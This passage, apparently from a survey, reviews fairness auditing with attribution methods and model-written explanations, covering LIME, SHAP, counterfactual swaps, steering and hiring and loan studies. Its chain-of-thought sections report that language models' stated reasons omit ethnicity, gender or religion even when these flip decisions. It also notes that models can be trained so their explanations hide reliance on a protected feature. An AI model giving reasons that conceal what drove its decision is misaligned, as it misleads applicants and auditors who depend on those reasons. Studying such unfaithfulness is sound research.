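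Deleting words may leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may change for that reason alone. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses "soft" versions of deletion tests, which blank out some of the numbers representing each word, in proportion to the word's attribution score.

### Disagreement between methods

Two attribution methods can rank the same words differently, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that practitioners have no principled, established way to resolve such disagreements. These disagreements can change an audit's conclusion. In the hate-speech audit, for example, the group that BERT served worst changed with the attribution method.

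Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is not evidence of error. A plain gradient and SHAP, for instance, measure different things, so a word could score high on one and low on the other. Before blaming a method, an auditor should check that both explain the same output, split the text into the same units and treat missing words the same way. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy linearity, completeness (scores that add up to the output) and a faithfulness-style criterion at once. Some disagreement will therefore remain even if the methods improve.

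Agreement between explanation methods wouldn't prove much either, since two methods can miss the same thing. A better test is to explain a model whose correct reasoning is known in advance.

### A test with known rules

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij used an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions. One is a minimum age of 60 for women and 65 for men. Another is living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient. The data had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones.

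The researchers trained small neural networks on two kinds of data. In the more realistic data, ineligible applicants usually failed several conditions at once, so a network that had learned only four of the six conditions could in theory score 98.95%. In the controlled data, each ineligible applicant failed exactly one. The researchers then built tests in which every condition but one was met, so a network could do well only if it had learned that condition. HANS works on much the same principle.

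| Training data | Ordinary test | Age and gender condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, 2,400 cases | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| Realistic, 50,000 cases | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| Controlled, 2,400 cases | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Controlled, 50,000 cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

SHAP exposed the problem in the network trained on 2,400 realistic cases. Gender and patient type were missing from the top 20 features, and distance scored about as low as the irrelevant features. For the network trained on 50,000 realistic cases, SHAP gave high scores to every relevant feature except gender, which only matters for applicants aged 60 to 64. The LIME explanations the researchers examined did not contradict these scores. An auditor would probably have approved this network, although it got more than a third of the distance cases wrong.

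SHAP arguably identified the features the network used, distance and patient type. But the network combined them wrongly, and a list of important features doesn't show how a model combines them. The same could happen with text. A person explaining why "The food was not good" is negative would mark "not". A classifier that treats "not" as negative whatever follows would also label the sentence correctly, and its explanation would highlight "not", but it would mislabel "not bad at all".

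Steging and colleagues showed that a model can have high accuracy and plausible explanations and still follow the wrong rule. They tested simple networks on artificial data, so their result doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice.

### Explanations that track the model better for some groups

Unfaithful explanations are a bigger problem for fairness if they are worse for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied this using fidelity, which is how closely a simple explanation model imitates the model it explains. With accuracy as the measure of agreement, the fidelity of explanation model E to the original model B is

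fidelity = (1/N) Σ_i 1[E(x_i) = B(x_i)]

The formula doesn't include the correct answer, because the explanation model should copy the original model's mistakes too.

A logistic regression and a neural network were trained on each of four datasets, then explained with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple model that imitate the original across the whole dataset. The LIME results, in percentage points, were as follows.

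| Prediction task | Groups | Logistic regression: worst group below average | Logistic regression: average gap between groups | Neural network: worst group below average | Neural network: average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
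| Reoffending | Race (2 groups) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps are large for neural networks on two datasets and small elsewhere. The worst-served group can be the majority. On the income data, the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below average and the other was 13.7 points above it, which implies that the worse-served sex made up about two-thirds of the data.

SHAP's gaps were zero when it used every feature because SHAP scores add up to the model's output by construction. The explanation therefore matches the output for everyone, even if the individual scores are wrong. Fidelity, like accuracy, compares only outputs, so an explanation model could have high fidelity while using different features from the original model.

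The gaps for both SHAP and LIME grew when explanations used fewer features, which matters because people usually want short explanations. Training the explanation models to do better on difficult cases or smaller groups narrowed the gaps on some datasets but didn't eliminate them.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that unequal errors in an explanation can change how fair the original model appears. Let r(x) = E(x) − B(x) be the explanation's error for one person, and let the parity gap be the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Averaging E(x) = B(x) + r(x) within each group and subtracting gives

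parity gap of E − parity gap of B = (mean r in group 1) − (mean r in group 0)

Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while its explanation model approves 52% and 48%. The mean errors are −8 points for men and +8 for women, so a 20-point gap looks like a 4-point gap. Opposite errors in the two groups could also make a fair model look unfair. The gap would stay the same if the mean errors had the same size and direction in both groups.

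*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) used a measure that depends on the feature scores themselves. They kept the five highest-scoring features fixed, added small random noise to all the others, and recorded how much the model's probability changed. If the explanation has found the features that matter, the probability should barely change. They tested six attribution methods on two kinds of model and three datasets, comparing men with women in two datasets and racial groups in the third.

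The probability moved significantly more for one group in 11 of the 36 combinations, compared with about two expected by chance. Seven of the 11 involved neural networks. Across all measures, including the number of important features, 30 of 162 comparisons were significant. These counts probably overstate the evidence, because each test compared averages from five random splits of the same data. A larger movement also doesn't necessarily mean a worse explanation. If the model is more sensitive to small changes for one group's cases, noise will move its output more for that group even when the top five features are the right ones.

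For logistic regression, Dai and colleagues could also compare the explanations' top five features with the model's weights. They found a significant difference between groups in 2 of 18 cases. Both cases involved methods that measure a feature's contribution, which depends on the person's value for the feature as well as on its weight. The differences may therefore come from the people's characteristics rather than from a fault in the explanations.

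For text, Dhaini and colleagues tested six attribution methods on four BERT-type models and GPT-2. Much of their data consists of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". This rules out one group's texts being harder to explain. Every method showed significant gender differences in some settings, including differences in the faithfulness, stability and complexity of explanations. The differences remained when the researchers trained models only on particularly unbiased data.

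In the pairs quoted here, though, the model's task was to identify gender, so the male and female sentences always had different labels. An explanation method that works less well for one label would therefore appear to work less well for one gender. Other tasks in the study, including one on recidivism, partly avoid this problem, but their texts are not matched.

### Why explanation quality differs, and what that does to an audit

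*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* attributes part of the problem to sparse data. LIME's linear approximation fits less well when a group has few training examples, or when the model's behaviour changes sharply around that group's cases. Explanations can also assign the influence of a protected attribute, such as race, to a related feature, such as postcode, or the reverse, which makes it harder to see what the model used. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) traces some group differences in explanations written by language models to people's feature values rather than to the protected attribute.

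A simple calculation shows how unequal faithfulness can distort a rationale audit. Suppose a method finds the model's real evidence in a share a of texts and highlights random words in the rest. If the real evidence overlaps with human marks by t, and random words overlap by 0.3, then

measured overlap = a × t + (1 − a) × 0.3

Take a = 0.9 for group A's texts and 0.6 for group B's.

| Situation | Real overlap, A | Real overlap, B | Measured overlap, A | Measured overlap, B |
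|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method creates a gap | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| The method masks a gap | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

This problem mainly affects audits that compare different texts, such as texts in different languages or posts about different communities. Jakobsen and colleagues compared annotators on the same sentences, so the attribution scores had the same errors for everyone. Random errors would pull every group's overlap towards the chance level, which would shrink real differences in reasons but not differences caused by how many words people mark. Non-random errors could still favour one group, for example if a method gives too much weight to a kind of word that older annotators tend to mark.

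### Checking explanations against counterfactual swaps

The best evidence that attribution scores are useful despite these problems comes from *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), which checked explanations against the model's behaviour rather than against human marks. The paper studied hate speech detection in online comments that mention a race, gender or religion. It excluded comments with slurs, since a slur can be a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

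They measured reliance on identity words by taking the attribution score of each identity word in a comment and keeping the one furthest from zero. They measured individual unfairness with a counterfactual swap. If f(x) is the model's probability for the label it predicts on comment x, and x(g′) is the same comment rewritten to mention group g′, then

individual unfairness = | f(x) − average of f(x(g′)) over the other groups |

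For example, a detector might give a comment about Muslims a 0.80 probability of being toxic, 0.70 if it mentions Christians instead and 0.74 if it mentions Jews. The average of the last two is 0.72, so the unfairness is 8 percentage points.

The models were BERT, RoBERTa and three instruction-tuned language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3-4B, illustrates hidden reliance. Its accuracy was the same for comments about men and women, but swapping the gender changed its predicted probability by an average of 2.41 points. For race, accuracy differed by only 0.6 points, but the share of toxic comments it missed differed by 13.25 points.

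#### Flagging biased predictions

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between reliance and unfairness for 16 variants of common attribution methods, and measured faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring words. The figures below are for race. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in output.

| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness |
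|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | 4.37 | 0.59 | 9.04 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, overall size | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

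How far an explanation can be trusted depends heavily on the method used to produce it. Averaging the gradients for the numbers that represent a word lets positive and negative values cancel, but measuring the gradients' overall size avoids this. A method that works on one model may also fail on another, as attention rollout did.

In another test, the researchers ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by the overall size of the gradient on identity words and flagged the top half. Average unfairness was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other half. Asking a language model to judge whether each prediction was biased worked much less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, which were less unfair than those it didn't flag. GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, whose average unfairness was 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others.

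Part of the gap between 5.02 and 0.09 may have little to do with identity words. When a model is almost certain of its answer, small changes to any word barely affect the answer's probability, so every gradient is small. Swapping the group also has little effect. Flagging large gradients could therefore partly amount to flagging uncertain predictions. The researchers report that raw scores worked better than scores normalised within each text, which is consistent with this explanation. Occlusion's success is also less surprising because deleting an identity word is similar to replacing it.

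#### Success without measured faithfulness

For BERT, the variant that correlated best with unfairness had one of the lowest comprehensiveness scores, while DecompX, the most faithful method by this measure, was only moderately good at detecting unfairness. This is partly because ignoring direction puts words that count against the predicted label near the top of the ranking, and masking those words doesn't lower the label's probability. But direction isn't needed to tell whether an identity word has a large effect.

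Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests involve all the words in a text, while their own test involves only identity words. So an explanation can be good enough to detect reliance on race without explaining the whole decision well. This weakens the objection for audits that look for group markers, but it gives less support to rationale audits, which need all the words ranked correctly.

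A small study with six annotators and 48 examples found something similar for people. The method they rated easiest to interpret helped them little in judging bias (a correlation of 0.12 with measured unfairness). Occlusion without direction helped more (0.43).

#### Choosing and training models

Explanations worked poorly for choosing the fairest model. The researchers compared standard models with versions they had trained or prompted to be less biased. They ranked the models by average reliance on identity words, as measured by each attribution method. No method consistently matched the simpler approach of measuring unfairness with swaps on a separate set of comments, which ranked the larger language models perfectly. Changing how a model is trained can change the scale of its attribution scores, so a model with a lower score than another doesn't necessarily rely less on identity words.

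Group differences in reliance also didn't predict group differences in accuracy or in either type of error. This is weak evidence that these differences are unrelated, because the error gaps on one set of comments didn't even predict the error gaps on another.

Explanations were more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty on attribution scores for identity words, much like the penalty Ross and colleagues used. Across methods, this consistently reduced group differences in missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't improve every measure of fairness. With one version of integrated gradients, BERT's racial gap in missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, but its accuracy gap rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points when the researchers tuned the penalty to reduce it.

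Reducing a model's reliance on mentions of race by other means can also make its errors less equal. When the researchers trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped, individual unfairness for race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap in missed toxic comments rose from 10.0 to 18.5.

#### Explanations as proof of fairness

Training a model on its explanations can make those explanations less useful for checking it. After debiasing, attention scores became much worse at detecting unfair predictions, especially when the training had used attention. Occlusion and most measures of gradient size still worked. An auditor should therefore check a model with a different explanation method from the one used to train it.

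Developers can also deliberately train a model so that its explanations hide its use of a protected feature. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that no method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair, because a fair and an unfair model can produce identical explanations. Such a method can still find evidence of a problem.

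Even the successful tests by Wang and colleagues cover only the use of group markers. An auditor could test whether a model responds more to some groups' reasons than to others' without attribution methods, by deleting the words each group marked, one group at a time, from the same reviews and comparing how much the model's output changes. This would measure the model's response to each group's reasons directly, though the comparison would need to account for how many words each group marks, and deletion would still leave some odd sentences.

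## Do language models reveal unequal reliance when they write out their reasons?

Auditors calculate attribution scores, but language models can also write their own explanations, often as a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. A recruiter or loan officer can read this reasoning without technical help and might reasonably take it as the grounds for the decision, even though it is just another output of the model. It may discuss only work experience or debt, and so look fair, when a different name or religion would have changed the decision.

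A counterfactual swap, which changes only the group marker in the input, can expose unequal reliance if the auditor reads both explanations and compares the decisions. Researchers call a bias unverbalised when the marker systematically changes decisions but the explanations rarely mention it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, where they included a hint at a particular answer in the prompt. The hint shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention it, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. On questions about social stereotypes, the models also justified stereotyped answers without acknowledging that a stereotype had played a part. In both cases, the researchers had to know in advance which influence to look for.

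### Searching for factors that the reasoning leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. They asked seven language models from 2025 to decide whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit a student (1,500 synthetic applications). Each model reasoned in writing before it decided.

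To start the search, another language model read 30 applications per task and proposed factors that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or how formally they write. It saw only the applications, so the decisions couldn't influence its suggestions. For each factor, a second model then wrote two versions of an application, for example by changing "Christopher" and "he" to "Christina" and "she". A third model checked whether the versions also differed in other ways, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed factors.

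The next step is to test whether the factor changes decisions. Pairs in which both versions get the same decision don't help with this, so the researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the decision flips. Let b be the number of applications that the model accepts only with the factor present, and c the number that it accepts only without it. If the factor has no effect, b and c should be about equal. A common form of the test statistic is

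χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs, and 70 flip in favour of the factor while 30 flip against it. The effect is 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points, and the statistic is 15.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001. Because the researchers tested dozens of factors on each model, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors. The resulting threshold was typically between 0.0003 and 0.0016.

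Finally, a language model judged whether the reasoning for each flipped pair cited the factor as a reason. Repeating a detail from the application didn't count as citing it, but dismissing the detail as irrelevant did. The researchers discarded any factor that the reasoning cited in more than 30% of flipped pairs. They had already dropped factors that a model routinely cited when it decided on the original applications.

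To check the method, the researchers instructed one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, to apply specific biases, either openly or in secret. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the judging model wrongly counted related terms as an admission. These errors make the search more likely to miss a hidden effect than to report one that doesn't exist.

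### Which way the hidden effects went

The table gives all the factors that passed both tests in at least one model.

| Task | Factor | Whom it favoured | Models | Effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Gender | Women | Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Race | Black applicants | Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7–5.1 |
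| Hiring | Spanish | Speakers of Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loans | Gender | Women | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Race or ethnicity | Minority applicants | QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Religion | Minority religions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Quality of English | Fluent writers | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1–4.8 |
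| Loans | Tone | Formal writers | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Gender | Women | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Race or ethnicity | Minority applicants | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 gender effects and 21 of the others, excluding Grok. These 43 effects are far from independent, because six of the factors in hiring were different ways of varying gender. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task covered only one software engineering job, so the preference for women might not extend to other occupations.

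A preference for fluent English works against people who make grammatical errors, many of whom are presumably not native speakers.

The 52 effects averaged 3.4 points. For 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, which is odd for effects that passed such a strict test. The likely reason is that the researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two separate samples and ignores the pairing. For ethnicity in Claude's loan decisions, the interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, about twice as wide as the reported p-value would imply. The intervals alone are therefore a weak reason to dismiss those 17 effects.

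A better reason to doubt the exact sizes is that a search that reports only results passing a strict threshold tends to pick estimates that chance has pushed upwards. In a follow-up, the researchers rewrote the altered résumés three times for Gemma 3 12B and measured the effects again. The four factors that the search had flagged across its runs (one for race, two for gender and one for Spanish) had an average effect of 1.6 points. Five factors that it had not flagged, including willingness to relocate and level of education, averaged 2.0. Race and gender therefore affected this model's output about as much as fairly minor résumé details did.

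### The same facts, described differently

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It didn't cite religion in either response. When it rejected the application, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, but when it approved the other, it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

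Another applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan.

Neither pair proves much by itself, because the model answered each version only once and with some randomness. A decision might have flipped even if the two applications had been identical. The evidence is that, across many pairs, flips favoured one group more often than the other. For ethnicity in Claude's loan decisions, the reported figures imply roughly 120 flips in favour of minority applicants and 30 against, and the reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of flipped cases.

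Chance flips also complicate the 30% threshold. In the invented example with 70 flips one way and 30 the other, the factor may have caused only about 40 of the 100 flips. If the model's written reasons cited the factor in 30 of those 40, the factor would still count as hidden. This probably made little difference in practice, because the citation rate was between 1.0% and 12.4% in the six examples for which the researchers give one.

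Leaving out a factor doesn't make the stated reasons false. Claude's doubts about the janitor's income may have led to the rejection, while his ethnicity affected whether those doubts arose. The explanation would then be accurate, but it would omit why the same income looked suspicious in one case and strong in the other. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the related argument that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Even so, someone who reads only the explanation can't discover that ethnicity mattered. Looking for prejudiced statements doesn't help much either. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers annotated 257 chains of thought and found that explicit gender bias was only one of several behaviours linked to biased answers. Some logically correct reasoning still ended in a biased answer.

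Whether a factor stays hidden depends on the task and the model. In one test of the hiring task, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than in loan decisions, but it appeared in the reasoning 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 mentioned one factor related to race in 6% of its responses to unaltered applications, compared with 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok sometimes added that the applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan. The search counts such a remark as disclosure even if the background still changes the decision, so Grok's short list of hidden effects doesn't show that it treats groups more equally.

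### Comparison with an earlier hiring study

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had already tested for race and gender bias in hiring, using the same collection of résumés. In simple tests, telling the model not to discriminate brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The gaps returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates were then up to 12 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for White candidates, and for women than for men. Removing the diversity-related phrases from the company description made little difference.

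These gaps are larger than the ones Arcuschin and colleagues reported, possibly because many of these gaps came from models that answered only yes or no. When the prompt included one company's description, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered directly and no measurable gap if they reasoned first. Adding the top-10% instruction brought the gap back even when the models reasoned first.

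The models' explanations did not reveal unequal reliance. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning of any model that showed a significant gap. The researchers then examined the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had flipped in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10–11% more often. Its reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

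Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces. To find a direction for race, the researchers averaged the activations for texts about White people and for otherwise similar texts about Black people, then took the difference between the averages. After rescaling, this gives a direction u of length 1. They then replaced every activation v with

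v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u is the activation's position along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every activation to that midpoint and leaves everything else about it unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender. In four open models, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The cost was a loss of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

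This is stronger evidence of reliance than finding information about race inside a model, because changing the information also changed the decisions. The directions came from separate synthetic texts, yet they worked on real résumés. They worked even when the résumés contained no name and the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black or mostly White college. That suggests the models were inferring race from the college, though colleges can also differ in prestige. The researchers read the reasoning of commercial models but could edit only open ones, so they haven't shown both an unacknowledged effect and its internal cause in the same model.

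### Does asking for reasons make decisions fairer?

The results above suggest that writing out reasons sometimes makes models more careful, so a company might ask for explanations even if it knows they are incomplete. However, a larger comparison gives little support for relying on this effect.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested an ethnicity and gender. In half the tests, the model had to write a two- or three-sentence explanation before its verdict. When models compared two résumés, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6.5 points without an explanation and 7.2 with one. When they scored résumés one at a time for a shortlist, the gap rose from 6.3 to 7.2. Some models improved and others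 got worse, and no statistical test found a significant trend in either direction.

In Singapore, résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, while those with markers of Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so the preference for minorities in the American-style tests is not a general rule. Some of the markers, such as membership of a robotics club, could be relevant to a job. But when Tan and colleagues varied only the languages, the version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models they tested.

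Explanations can also look even-handed while another output, such as a salary estimate, differs. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries and write short recommendations. The male version of a résumé got an average estimate 0.98% to 2.82% higher than the female version. Most of the versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, so the researchers repeated the test on 300 résumés, changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male version still got a higher estimate from three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as a senior expert.

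The same change rarely had a significant effect on how warm or assertive the applicant sounded in the written recommendation. A manager who checked the recommendations for stereotyped language would probably have missed the difference in pay. However, the models wrote the recommendations in response to a separate request, not to explain their salary estimates.

### Differences inside a model that don't reach its output

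Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for an internal difference between groups that doesn't appear in the model's behaviour. They studied three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and measured each model's estimate of its user's expertise.

They first collected sentences by self-described experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by beginners. Subtracting the average activation for the beginners from the average for the experts gives an expertise direction e. If h is the activation at the end of a user's message, the expertise score is

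E = h · e / ‖e‖

so a message that lies further along the direction gets a higher score. As a measure of behaviour, the researchers used the reading level of the model's answer. They averaged two standard formulas, one based on the length of sentences and words, the other on sentence length and the share of words that a typical ten-year-old wouldn't know.

A score like this might have nothing to do with how the model behaves. To find out, the researchers used steering, which means adding a multiple of e to the activations while the model is running:

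h̃ = h + αe

A positive α generally made the answers harder to read, and a negative α made them easier. Steering also changed how often the models would hire people from a set of 111 résumés.

| Model | Hiring rate, steered towards "beginner" | Unchanged | Steered towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

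The researchers then asked 2,000 professional questions, adding details such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm Hispanic". According to the main text, these details shifted the expertise score. For instance, Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users higher than Hispanic and Asian users. The reading level of the answers mostly stayed the same across race and gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model.

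Other parts of the same paper weaken this conclusion. The caption to the main results reports no significant differences between genders or races. In the hiring task, the main text suggests that internal signals differ between groups, but the appendix finds no significant difference in hiring rates or expertise scores. Gemma-2-2B's average scores for the four combinations of race and gender ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. Income had a clearer effect, but it also changed the reading level of the answers, so an ordinary test of behaviour would have detected it.

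Steering shows that a large artificial push along this direction can change a decision, but not that the small differences between groups do. In Llama-3-8B, the candidates the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. An internal difference that never affects the output is at most a warning of unequal reliance. It could start to affect the output under a different prompt or after further training, but the study didn't test this.

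### Newer models

The size and direction of these effects have changed between generations of models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. The models released since 2024 showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black applicants and women, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender. But these models answered with one word, and the researchers switched off their hidden reasoning where it was available.

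*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), a test from November 2026, includes two more recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Both scored 572 real résumés for 11 jobs. The researchers then added one line to a résumé, giving a gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or a name that suggested one. The added line had no significant effect on either model's scores or rankings.

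The researchers also scored the unchanged résumés seven times to see how much the results vary from run to run. They compared each run's top five candidates for each job with the top five by average score.

| Model | Top-five candidates displaced by a rerun | Top-five candidates displaced by an added line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |

For Sol, adding a group marker changed the shortlist less than rerunning the model did. For Luna, Ul Haq and colleagues call the two effects comparable, but nearly every added line displaced more candidates than a rerun did. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the rerun figure is measured against an average over seven runs. Comparing groups is more informative. Stating that the applicant was male or female displaced the same share of candidates, 37.0%. Stating that the applicant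 was Asian displaced 50.0%, compared with 38.9% for White, a difference of only about six résumés.

Luna's scores for the same résumé typically varied by about 4 points out of 100, so the test could easily have missed an average effect of less than half a point. JEV, a model that returns scores without generating text, varied much less between runs and showed significant differences between groups, all smaller than 0.4 points. Any average effect in the GPT-6 models may be just as small, but the noise makes this hard to confirm. The models returned only ratings against a fixed set of criteria, so the test can't show whether their written explanations would mention the influence of a group marker.

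## Does hidden unequal reliance lead to unequal errors later?

The main practical worry about unequal reliance is that a model that relies on weaker evidence for one group will make more errors on that group after a distribution shift, even if it was equally accurate for everyone in testing. In the invented product-review example, accuracy for one group fell from 90% to 50% once the brand stopped predicting the label. Jakobsen and colleagues predicted something similar for their annotator groups but didn't test it.

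### What a test would need

A direct test has two steps, and the order matters. Researchers first measure how much the model relies on weak evidence for each group, and so predict which group will lose more. They then run the same model on new data and compare errors by group. For groups A and B,

new error gap = old error gap + (rise in B's error rate) − (rise in A's error rate)

The prediction is about how much each group's errors rise, so an error gap that existed from the start doesn't confirm it. A gap that first appears at a new hospital isn't conclusive either, because that hospital might take blurrier scans of one group. A convincing test would compare many models and check whether those with the most unequal reliance also show the largest change in the gap.

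Researchers also have to define what counts as an error for a group. This is easy when the groups are made up of people shown in photographs or scans. When the groups are annotators, as in the audit by age and ethnicity, researchers could count how often the model disagrees with the labels each group gives to new texts.

### Gender in image captions

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied an image-captioning model that often inferred a person's gender from the surroundings. They used photographs whose human-written captions mentioned a man or a woman but never both, with roughly three photographs of men for every one of women. They counted an error when the model used the wrong gender, but not when it wrote a neutral word such as "person".

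To find which part of each photograph the model relied on most, the researchers divided it into a 10 × 10 grid and blanked out one cell at a time. They measured how far this lowered the model's probability for the word "man" or "woman" in a human-written caption. For the standard model, the cell with the largest drop lay on the person in 42.8% of photographs, compared with 21.3% for a random point. In one photograph, the model correctly wrote "man" although the cell with the largest drop was elsewhere in the scene.

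The researchers also built a balanced test set of 500 men and 500 women. The table compares the standard model with two simple remedies and with Equalizer, the researchers' own method.

| Training method | Error, skewed test set | Error, balanced test set | Women called men, skewed set | Men called women, skewed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.8% | 19.3% | 34.1% | 4.2% |
| Equal numbers of men and women in training | 12.9% | 18.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% |
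| Extra weight on gendered words | 13.6% | 16.3% | 29.8% | 7.0% |
| Equalizer | 7.0% | 8.1% | 13.0% | 4.6% |

The larger share of women in the balanced set can explain why the standard model's error rate rose by half there, even though the rise seems to fit the prediction. The model already misgendered 34.1% of women and 4.2% of men on the skewed set. Those figures average 19.2%, almost exactly the error rate on the balanced set, so there is no sign that the model got worse for either gender. The overall score on the skewed set hid the problem, but a breakdown by gender would have revealed it.

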